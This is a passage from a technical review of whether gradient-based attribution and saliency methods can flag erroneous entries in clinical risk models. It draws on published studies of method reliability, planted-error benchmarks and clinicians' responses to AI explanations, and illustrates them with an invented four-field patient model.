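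*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed that adding a constant to an input can mislead many saliency methods even when it has no effect on the model. Suppose a hospital stores heart rate as beats per minute above 80, so that 90 becomes 10. Changing the constant in the invented model from −9 to −5 keeps every prediction the same. The gradient stays at 0.05, but gradient times input on the logit falls from 4.5 to 0.5, and heart rate drops from the highest-ranked field to the lowest. Integrated gradients stay the same only if the designer shifts the reference value too. If the software always uses zero as the reference, it compares the patient with a heart rate of 0 in one version and 80 in the other.

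### Retraining with other seeds

Training a neural network involves random choices, controlled by a number called the seed. A team can retrain the model with several seeds and count how often the same fields are flagged. The flags often change when two fields carry the same information.

Suppose the invented model had two heart-rate fields, one from the nurse and one from a monitor, which nearly always agree. Its predictions would hardly change whether the whole weight of 0.05 was on the nurse's field, the whole weight was on the monitor's, or each had 0.025. With all the weight on the nurse's field, that field scores 0.200 and the monitor's scores zero. With an even split, both score 0.100, so neither reaches a review threshold of 0.15. The scores are faithful in every version, because an error in one of two equally weighted fields has half the effect it would have if that field carried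 all the weight.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public tabular datasets, mostly using SHAP on boosted trees, and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. It also gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of correlated fields cannot at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every field in order. The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank the fields in opposite orders. For neural networks, the order depends on the random starting weights.

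One remedy is to average the scores from at least 25 models and report interchangeable fields as tied. This reduced reversals to below 1%. But if a hospital uses only one of the 25 models, the average may flag a field that this model does not use. The hospital could instead base its decisions on the average prediction of all 25 models, and the average of their gradients would then accurately describe the system in use.

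There is less evidence on gradients. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested gradient attributions on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Across four seeds, the top-ranked stop matched between pairs of networks only about half the time. The top-ranked type of information matched much more often for some networks, up to 99% of the time. This suggests that a flag on a group of related fields, such as all the heart-rate measurements, would be more stable than a flag on a single field.

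Small datasets make the problem worse. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) split each of three education datasets into training and test data 100 times. Importance scores were stable on the dataset that did best in the paper's audit, but on a dataset with only 145 records, the scores from a random forest typically varied by 18% to 41% of their average.

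The scores also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5. These were mainly comparisons between different types of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. Models of the same type trained on the same data agreed almost perfectly. This seems to contradict the results of Caraker and colleagues, but the two studies use different measures. If two neighbouring fields in a list of 20 swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.998, but a flag can move from one field to the other.

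If a hospital replaces logistic regression with boosted trees, the flags may change even for patients whose predictions stay the same. Both sets of scores can still be faithful, because the two models can reach the same prediction using different fields.

### Comparing methods

Comparing the output of several methods is common, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than rerunning the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 were familiar with disagreements between methods. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses either described an arbitrary way of resolving a disagreement, such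 as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way at all.

One measure of agreement between two methods is the share of their top few fields that they have in common. For the invented patient, heart rate and prior admissions have the highest sensitivity scores, while creatinine and prior admissions have the highest integrated gradients, so the agreement on the top two fields is 50%. The rank correlation over all four fields is only 0.2. Both rankings are still correct, because the methods measure different things.

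Disagreement between two methods points to an error only when they should give the same answer. For example, the gradient and a forward difference with a very small step should nearly match in a smooth model, so a large gap between them suggests a bug.

Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that these methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model responds to a realistic error.

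### Two theoretical limits

Some problems can escape all these tests, or look like bad luck with a particular model, when they are really properties of the method. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe one that affects networks with a separate score, or logit, for each class. Because only the differences between these scores matter, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes each gradient:

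$$\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

Suppose the invented model has a score for "deteriorates", equal to the logit from the earlier examples, and a score for "stays stable" that is always zero. Subtracting 0.9 times creatinine from both scores leaves every patient's probability unchanged but removes creatinine from the "deteriorates" score. The gradient of that score with respect to creatinine is then zero, so a flag based on that score alone would never select creatinine. A developer could deliberately use this kind of change to make a model's explanations look harmless without changing its decisions.

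The remedy, as given earlier, is to differentiate the probability or the difference between the two scores. A model with a single output doesn't have this problem, because its probability determines its logit. Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend using probabilities or accuracy, rather than individual logits, to measure the change in output when testing a method.

Models with nearly the same outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(100h)$ to the invented patient's probability, where $h$ is her heart rate, changes the output by at most 0.001. But it can change the gradient by 0.1 per beat, about nine times the original gradient. Only a test with realistic changes in heart rate would show that the ripple is unimportant.

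*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change from the reference prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per field, each field's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

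Suppose a model's only input is heart rate, and it gives a probability of 0.3 at the reference value of 80 and 0.5 at the recorded value of 90. SHAP and integrated gradients both assign heart rate the difference, 0.2. But the model's curve could be rising, falling or flat at 90 and still pass through those two points, so the attribution does not show whether a slightly higher heart rate would raise the predicted risk.

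The theorem extends this to models with many fields. A user who sees only the attribution has to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the recorded value, such as rising or falling. In the worst case, the user's chances of correctly recognising each behaviour add up to no more than 1, which is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the field can vary continuously around its recorded value and that the reference includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the record with simple bends elsewhere. The last assumption holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, for which the methods give correct answers. Knowledge about the data or the training procedure might also help a user do better than guessing.

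To see whether attributions are more reliable on real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a field's range, they tested whether attributions could show if raising the field would increase the output, and if the output was unusually responsive to that field. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some datasets but no better than guessing on others.

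The paper proves that plain gradients do better, and always show whether a model responds to a small enough change in a field. How small the change must be depends on the model, and a typing error may be much larger.

If the question is about one field, rerunning the model answers it directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the field, and the user wants to know whether any change of up to $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real response with probability

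$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The paper estimates that testing ten fields changing together takes about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. Finding errors that matter only in combination can therefore take far more trials than checking fields one at a time.

### A high score for a field unrelated to the outcome

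A score can pass every test and still surprise a reviewer. Suppose a hospital's creatinine analyser drifts from day to day, so each reading is the patient's true creatinine plus the day's drift. The record also contains the analyser's error on a control sample, which equals the drift. Drift has nothing to do with whether patients deteriorate, but subtracting it from the reading gives the true creatinine. A well-trained model would therefore include this term in its logit:

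$$0.9\,(\text{creatinine reading}-\text{control error})$$

The gradients for the two fields are 0.9 and −0.9. If the standard deviation is 0.8 mg/dL for true creatinine and 0.6 mg/dL for the drift, it is 1.0 mg/dL for the readings. The rescaled scores are then 0.90 for the reading and 0.54 for the control error, even though the control error is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a field a suppressor variable, because it removes irrelevant variation from another field. The control error is still useful to the model, because the reading alone would explain only 64% of the variation in true creatinine.

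Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model is its weights. The score for the control error is therefore perfectly faithful. It is also useful for error-checking, because a wrong control value changes the predicted risk as much as an equally large error in the reading. But a doctor would be wrong to take the flag as a reason for the patient's risk.

Gradients can also favour fields that are related to the outcome for the wrong reasons. In *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, Balan and Feng (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 5,000 genes. The 50 genes with the largest average gradients included muscle genes and general markers of immune activity, which probably reflected the mix of tissue in each sample. A new network trained on only those 50 genes ranked samples less accurately than one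 trained on all 5,000, scoring 0.832 compared with 0.903 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Using fewer genes does not fully explain the drop, because 17 genes that a language model chose from the 50 scored 0.927. The comparison used one data split and one seed, so the exact differences are uncertain, but it still shows why a team shouldn't treat the highest-scoring fields as the causes of an outcome.

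### Models that are easier to check

A designer can also train the model to have steadier gradients. Some training methods penalise large or rapidly changing gradients, while adversarial training uses deliberately altered inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies in which adversarial training made saliency maps of images clearer to people. Their own penalty, which brings a network's gradients closer to the structure of its training data, also improved the maps. In one version, it reduced accuracy on a 100-category image task from 78.0% to 72.2%, though other settings reduced it less. A clearer map is weak evidence that the scores describe the model faithfully, so a team that tries these methods on tabular data should still rerun the model with realistic changes to the input fields.

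A more radical answer is to use a model whose workings people can read. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case for such models in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that someone adds afterwards can help with inspection, but it does not make the prediction rule itself transparent. In an additive model, the logit is a constant plus a separate curve for each field:

$$\text{logit}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

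In an additive model, if a reviewer corrects field $j$ from $x_j$ to $v$, the logit changes by exactly $f_j(v)-f_j(x_j)$, regardless of the size of the correction or the values of the other fields. The invented patient's model is additive, and each $f_j$ is a straight line. Correcting a heart rate of 190 to 90 lowers the logit by 5, and anyone with the heart-rate line can read this change from it without computing a gradient.

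The usual objection to such models is that they are less accurate. Zhao and Welsch compared several on six tabular datasets, including ones on diabetes, heart disease and credit risk, using 1,000 random splits of each. An Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a flexible curve for each field, scored 0.001 to 0.023 below XGBoost, a leading boosted-tree model, on the 0.5-to-1 scale. Logistic regression scored 0.007 to 0.057 below XGBoost. On every dataset, the Explainable Boosting Machine closed more than half of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost.

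Zhao and Welsch's own model replaces the curves with simple rules. In records of patients with liver disease, one rule selected patients with bilirubin (a blood measure of liver function) of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of these, 58.1% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% of all patients. The model was 0.004 to 0.040 less accurate than XGBoost, but on three datasets, missing or noisy values reduced its accuracy less than that of any other model tested.

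For many tables, these losses may be acceptable in exchange for knowing exactly how the model responds to each field. They could be larger where fields interact strongly, for example if a high creatinine were much more dangerous in young patients than in old ones. A purely additive model cannot represent this, although some versions allow a few selected interactions. Additive models can also divide weight arbitrarily between duplicate fields, and they give a suppressor variable its own curve like any other field. Reviewers still need a separate estimate of suspicion.

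## Testing whether flags find errors

A sensitivity score can describe a model perfectly and still fail to pick out wrong entries. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) defines a critical cell as one that is both wrong and relevant to the question someone is asking of the table. If $E$ is the set of wrong cells and $D$ is the set of cells that can affect the answer, the critical cells are

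$$C=E\cap D$$

A faithful sensitivity score helps to identify $D$, but finding $E$ takes other information.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove a related limit. They ask which input is to blame when a prediction $f(x)$ differs from the outcome $y$ that someone later observes. An analyst might try to explain the gap $f(x)-y$ instead of the prediction, but $y$ does not depend on the inputs, so

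$$\frac{\partial (f(x)-y)}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

The scores are therefore the same whether the prediction was right or badly wrong. Idé and Abe prove this for integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, and the line above shows it for plain gradients. Their method searches for the change to the inputs that would make the observed outcome $y$ most likely, so a ward cannot use it until the patient has deteriorated or recovered.

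Flags can do poorly at finding errors, as in the invented four-field model. Suppose staff have time for 1,000 checks across 1,000 records, and errors occur at the rates assumed earlier (0.1% for age, 1% for creatinine, 2% for heart rate and 10% for prior admissions). The records then contain 131 errors on average. Because the model is a logistic regression, heart rate has the highest rescaled score in every record.

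| How staff choose 1,000 checks | Errors found | Flag precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity score (always heart rate) | 20 | 2% | 15% |
| One random field per record | 33 | 3.3% | 25% |
| Every field in the 250 cases nearest the decision threshold | 33 | 3.3% | 25% |
| Highest error rate (always prior admissions) | 100 | 10% | 76% |

The third row assumes that errors are as common near the decision threshold as elsewhere. The sensitivity scores describe the model exactly, but using them to choose fields finds fewer errors than choosing at random. A typical heart-rate error changes the invented patient's risk by about 0.22, compared with 0.13 for a typical error in prior admissions, but this does not make up for finding a fifth as many errors. With a neural network, the top-scoring field would vary between records, but it still would not be especially likely to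 contain the error.

### Planting errors in past records

A hospital can make the same comparison with its own model. Real corrections are the best material, but fully checked records are scarce, so the designer can plant known errors in them:

1. Take past records that staff have checked in full, and leave out any that the designer used to build the flags.
2. Write errors into copies of these records, in proportions that match past corrections.
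3. Run the model on the altered copies and rank the fields by each method.
4. Give every method the same number of checks.
5. Count the planted errors that each method finds, and the decisions that correcting them would restore.
6. Repeat with new errors, then try the methods on a smaller set of real ones.

The test should compare the proposed flags with random choice, range checks, suspicion alone, and model confidence (checking the cases nearest the decision threshold). Suspicion alone is the hardest to beat. If multiplying suspicion by the gradient restores no more decisions than suspicion alone, the gradient adds nothing to the review.

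The result depends heavily on which errors the designer plants. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) argues that planted errors should follow the patterns of real ones, and that random alterations are not enough. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by its type, rate and mechanism. The type is the change to the value, such as multiplying it by ten to mimic a wrong unit. The mechanism determines whether errors fall at random, in records with a certain value in another column, or at certain values of the field itself. On a ward, wrong units might come from a single laboratory, and miscounted breaths might be more common when the patient is breathing fast.

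The share of flags that mark real errors depends on how common errors are in the data. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) follows a common practice by planting errors in 10%, 20% or 30% of cells. In two collections of real tables, *Auto-Test* (2025) found errors in only 3.9% and 3.3% of columns. Chandler and colleagues report a detector that predicts each field from the others and flags values outside a plausible set. It typically found about 65% of planted errors and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of correct entries. At those rates, 92% of its flags mark real errors if 10% of entries are wrong, but only about 50% do if 1% are wrong.

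Even 50% precision would be a demanding standard for a gradient flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 20 fields each, this detector would find 130 of the 200 errors with about 260 checks. But real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and not every detector does so well. Some detectors in *REIN* (2023), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, had a precision of 8% to 16%.

Range checks are the simplest alternative. Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling*, had three physicians write limits for intensive-care data. The possible range for heart rate is 30 to 200 beats per minute. If the invented patient's heart rate of 90 were mistyped, this range would catch a 9 but not a 190. There are also limits on how fast a value can change, which might catch the 190 if an earlier reading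 was normal, and on how values can combine. For example, if bicarbonate is below 10, base excess (another measure of the blood's acidity) cannot be above zero. *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records* warns that checks for missing and implausible values are not enough, because a plausible value can still be inaccurate. A designer should therefore report results separately for gross and small errors, since a test with only gross errors would favour range checks.

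A planted-error test can also be circular. In the table above, the checks were chosen using the same error rates that generated the errors. A fair test would estimate the rates used to choose the checks from other records. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* notes that the amount of noise in clinical data is often unknown. The designer should therefore also try several rates.

### What entry errors do to predictions

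The protocol counts restored decisions because a model's overall accuracy can hide the damage errors do to individual patients. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* examined CHA2DS2-VASc, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Many of the recorded risk factors were wrong, but these errors did not harm the score's overall performance. According to the paper, however, errors can change the actual risk of patients with a given score.

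One explanation, from *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms*, is that random errors distort the estimate for an individual but do not systematically bias the ranking of patients by risk. But *Erroneous data* points out that a wrong diagnosis in the record can lead to the wrong treatment for that patient, however well the model performs on average.

Arora and colleagues found that correcting impossible values greatly improved a model's overall performance, but the reason is unclear. They trained the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on data from 40,336 patients. Its score on the 0.5-to-1 ranking scale rose from 0.785 to 0.882 when software first moved impossible values to the nearest possible ones. That step also adjusted the values used to fill gaps in the data. The model reached 0.833 with a standard gap-filling method and no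 physical limits, so some of the improvement probably came from better handling of missing values.

Cleaning data can even make predictions worse. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* describes how this can happen when researchers correct the training data by hand but the hospital cannot do the same with live records. The model learns from accurate values and then has to make predictions from inaccurate ones.

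### Gradients of an anomaly score

No published study appears to have run the planted-error test with gradient flags on a risk model. Takeishi and Kawahara ran the closest experiment on tabular data in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (2020). They explained an anomaly score, which measures how unusual a record is, rather than a prediction about the patient. They shifted one randomly chosen field in normal records by one to two standard deviations and checked how highly each method ranked that field. A method scored 1 if it ranked the altered field first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. They averaged the scores over 100 trials.

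On thyroid data with six fields, where random ranking would average 0.41, integrated gradients scored between 0.79 and 0.83 with three of the four anomaly detectors but only 0.22 with the fourth. Takeishi and Kawahara's method, which was designed for anomaly scores, reached 0.90 with its best detector. Simpler methods sometimes scored higher than integrated gradients. On computer-intrusion data, with one detector, scoring each field separately gave 0.87, compared with 0.55 for integrated gradients. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) found that integrated gradients identified the fields behind anomalies more accurately than SHAP or LIME, including in flight data from an aircraft with a failing fuel pump.

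These results suggest that gradients can locate wrong entries if the designer differentiates a measure of suspicion. Suppose, as before, that heart rates on the ward follow a normal distribution with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 18. If the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability density, its rescaled gradient is

$$\frac{|x-85|}{18}$$

This is 0.28 for a heart rate of 90 and 5.8 for the mistyped 190. The rescaled gradient of the predicted risk instead falls from 0.200 to 0.003. For a single field, though, the formula is just the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Gradients become more useful when the anomaly score depends on combinations of fields.

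### Hospital alerts and laboratory results

In the closest clinical study of tabular data, *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) tested whether gradients pick out relevant results. They used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and trained neural networks to predict death in hospital from a sequence of laboratory results and vital signs. An alert occurred when the predicted risk rose by at least half, to 0.2 or more, between 12 and 24 hours after admission.

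For each alert, every method selected three new results from different tests. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts and more than 800 results. They could see the patient's chart up to the 12-hour point and judged how strongly each new result indicated that the patient had got worse. A result counted as correct if they rated it "very likely" or "extremely likely" to indicate this.

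Hardt and colleagues ran a second test on acute kidney injury, using 100 cases. They counted a method as correct if its top choice was a recent creatinine or urine measurement.

| Method | Precision of top three, mortality alerts | Precision of top one, kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradients | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Change in risk after each result | 0.40 | 0.47 |
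| Odds ratio | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 |

For mortality, the 95% interval for plain gradients (0.23 to 0.39) overlaps the one for random choice (0.16 to 0.33), so it is uncertain whether plain gradients helped. Temporal integrated gradients clearly did better than both. But the odds ratio, a simple statistic that compares how common a range of values is among patients who died and those who survived, did almost as well as temporal integrated gradients, and the intervals for these two methods overlap heavily.

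Temporal integrated gradients use the patient's own earlier results as the reference record. The reference keeps every result from before the doctor's last visit and replaces each later result with the last value of the same test before the visit. Suppose a patient's temperature is 99 °F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the doctor visited at 1:30. The reference sequence is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The rest of the calculation follows ordinary integrated gradients. Only the last two readings can receive a nonzero score, because the first two are the same as in the reference.

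In one patient with suspected sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The temporal method selected a fall in diastolic blood pressure from 72 to 55, a fall in mean pressure from 95 to 74, and low urine output. The raters accepted all three. The odds ratio method selected a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, and the raters rejected the oxygen level. Hardt and colleagues suspect that such a level is more common in patients on ventilators and so indicates high risk only indirectly.

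The difference between the two tasks helps explain why plain gradients did so much better on kidney injury. In that test, kidney injury was defined by a rule about creatinine and urine output. A network that has learned the rule must respond to those two measurements, so a faithful gradient should highlight them. In the mortality task, many results affect the prediction, and the raters wanted evidence that the patient had changed. A plain gradient at the current value does not compare that value with the earlier one. The precisions are also not directly comparable, because three choices were scored in one task and one in the other.

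Neither task tested whether the selected values were wrong. The raters' instructions gave a respiratory rate of 32 as an example of a result to mark 4 instead of 5, because it might be a measurement error. An error flag should instead give a doubtful value a higher score. Hardt and colleagues also removed outliers before giving the data to the network, which probably excluded the largest errors. The alerts and explanations came from different models, so a selected result may not have caused the alert.

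### Chest X-rays at three sites

A flag might instead indicate that the prediction itself is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, two common types of image model, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both models on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the positive decisions were wrong.

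Chapagai and colleagues reduced each saliency map to one number, the chest's share of the saliency divided by its share of the image area. Their main saliency method was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features a network has detected in different parts of an image. If wrong decisions came from relying on the wrong part of the image, the maps for those decisions should be less concentrated on the chest than the maps for correct ones.

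The study measured error detection by how often a score ranks a correct decision above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For positive decisions at NIH, saliency scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the margin scored 0.646 and 0.660. A second test used an error detector fitted to NIH data, based on the margin and how much the prediction changed when the image was mirrored. Adding saliency improved this detector by at most 0.008 at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement above 0.011.

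For the convolutional network, adding saliency made error detection worse in Hanoi by 0.023. The detector had learned from the NIH data that maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors, but in Hanoi they went with fewer. Much of this reversal probably reflects the different mix of findings at each site. Refitting the detector with local labels did not improve detection of false positives at any site. It improved detection of missed findings in some cases, by 0.024 to 0.052, but this analysis was exploratory.

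The maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They still revealed little about errors, because the evidence behind a false positive usually lies in the chest too. In the convolutional network, the map's values before Grad-CAM drops the negative ones also add up exactly to a multiple of the class score minus a constant, so that map cannot provide an independent check on the score. The gradient-times-input products for the invented patient similarly add up to her logit plus 9.

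For tables too, a designer who wants to use sensitivity scores to detect wrong predictions should test whether they add information beyond the margin, and should repeat the test at each new site. The figure of 0.011 does not carry over, because a table has no equivalent of the chest region and Chapagai and colleagues tested only that one summary of each map. They also tested for wrong predictions, not wrong entries. The study had no human readers, so it does not show what radiologists would do with the maps.

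### Faulty models

Explanations might also help people to notice that a whole model is defective. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built faults into image classifiers. They trained one network on images that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds, and gradient-based maps highlighted them. For another network, they mislabelled 10% of the training images. The maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the correct labels, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

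In the same study, 54 people rated whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale. They rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on backgrounds. When shown its gradient maps, they gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for a sound model, and some still recommended it.

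The maps in that experiment clearly showed the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied faults that the user does not know to look for. Some of their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays and had learned to rely on a hospital tag in the image. When an image contained the tag, gradient maps from a faulty network had a similarity of 0.65 to a map marking only the tag. But maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, reached 0.56, so a user could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. When the image had no tag, the maps did not reliably reveal the fault. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

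One possible reason for the false alarms is that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task, according to the full title of *Feature salience* (2026). A bright tag could then attract attribution in any network.

In the 2022 study, 200 participants rated sound and faulty dog-breed classifiers. Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rejected a faulty model only when they had the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown faults.

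All of these experiments used images. A specific suspicion is easier to test with tabular data, because a team that thinks its model relies too much on the ward code can change that field and rerun the model. As with images, the harder problem is finding a reliance that nobody suspects. A reviewer who sees flags only on heart rate and creatinine has no reason to think of the ward code.

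## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

In most experiments with clinicians, a model recommended a treatment or predicted a risk, and the screen also listed the fields that most influenced the output. Like field flags, this list drew attention to a few entries in the record. But the clinicians used it to judge the model's advice, and their task never included looking for wrong entries.

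To find out what such a list adds, researchers have to compare advice shown with the list to the same advice shown alone, and include some wrong advice. An explanation that makes clinicians follow a model more often helps when the model is right, but increases over-reliance (following a mistaken output) when the model is wrong. Many studies omit either the advice-only comparison or the wrong advice, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

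### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Of the 17 cases each clinician saw, five came without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and labelled each as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of how accurate the advice was.

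Five experienced specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. Without advice, it was 0.357. Some recommendations had no explanation or only a placebo sentence about diagnosis codes. Others came with a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation, or with a list of relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

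| Explanation | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation was the only combination that scored significantly below 0.357. However, the data are too weak to show that the explanation made the wrong advice more harmful. Wrong advice alone scored 0.298, and its 95% interval (0.250 to 0.345) overlaps a good deal with the interval for wrong advice with the explanation (0.214 to 0.310). The safer conclusion is that highlighting parts of the history did not protect clinicians from bad advice.

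Good advice did not help much either. A clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the average with advice was 0.356, almost the same as without it. Clinicians rated wrong advice as only slightly less helpful than good advice (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5) and were about equally confident in their choices with either. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar.

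This format is quite close to a field flag, since the clinicians saw a short record with a few items highlighted. But the highlights were meant to justify a choice of drug, and everything in the record was true.

### Setting doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested a similar display on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor saw the case alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the most important features.

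The AI suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, and the suggestion with a list of variables shifted it by 85 ml per hour. Both shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The list therefore had no measurable effect beyond that of the advice, and it did not slow the doctors down. The advice may already have had all the influence it could, or the list may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Because there is no agreed best dose for these patients, the experiment can show how much the doses changed but not whether they got better or worse.

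The same group then studied whether doctors turn to explanations when AI advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. They prescribed doses, then saw a safe or an unsafe AI suggestion on a large screen next to four kinds of explanation, including feature importance, and could revise their doses.

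The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from the suggestion itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, and the study was too small to tell whether that gap was real. The doctors seem to have noticed something odd about the dose and studied it rather than the explanations.

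A flaw in the design is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the suggestion was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely could not have exposed the unsafe dose. A hospital that uses sensitivity scores to explain alerts could face a similar problem, because the scores do not depend on whether a prediction turns out to be right.

Clinicians do act on AI advice, but they often ignore the explanation. In another simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals decided whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to oral ones. Many decisions were the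 same with and without the AI system, and clinicians could recognise and disregard incorrect advice. Where the system affected decisions, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics. When explanations were available, clinicians used them only 9% of the time.

A flag inside the record would be harder to overlook than an explanation clinicians have to open. That could be an advantage, but a badly chosen flag would take up time that an unopened explanation does not.

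### Integrated gradients on a deterioration model

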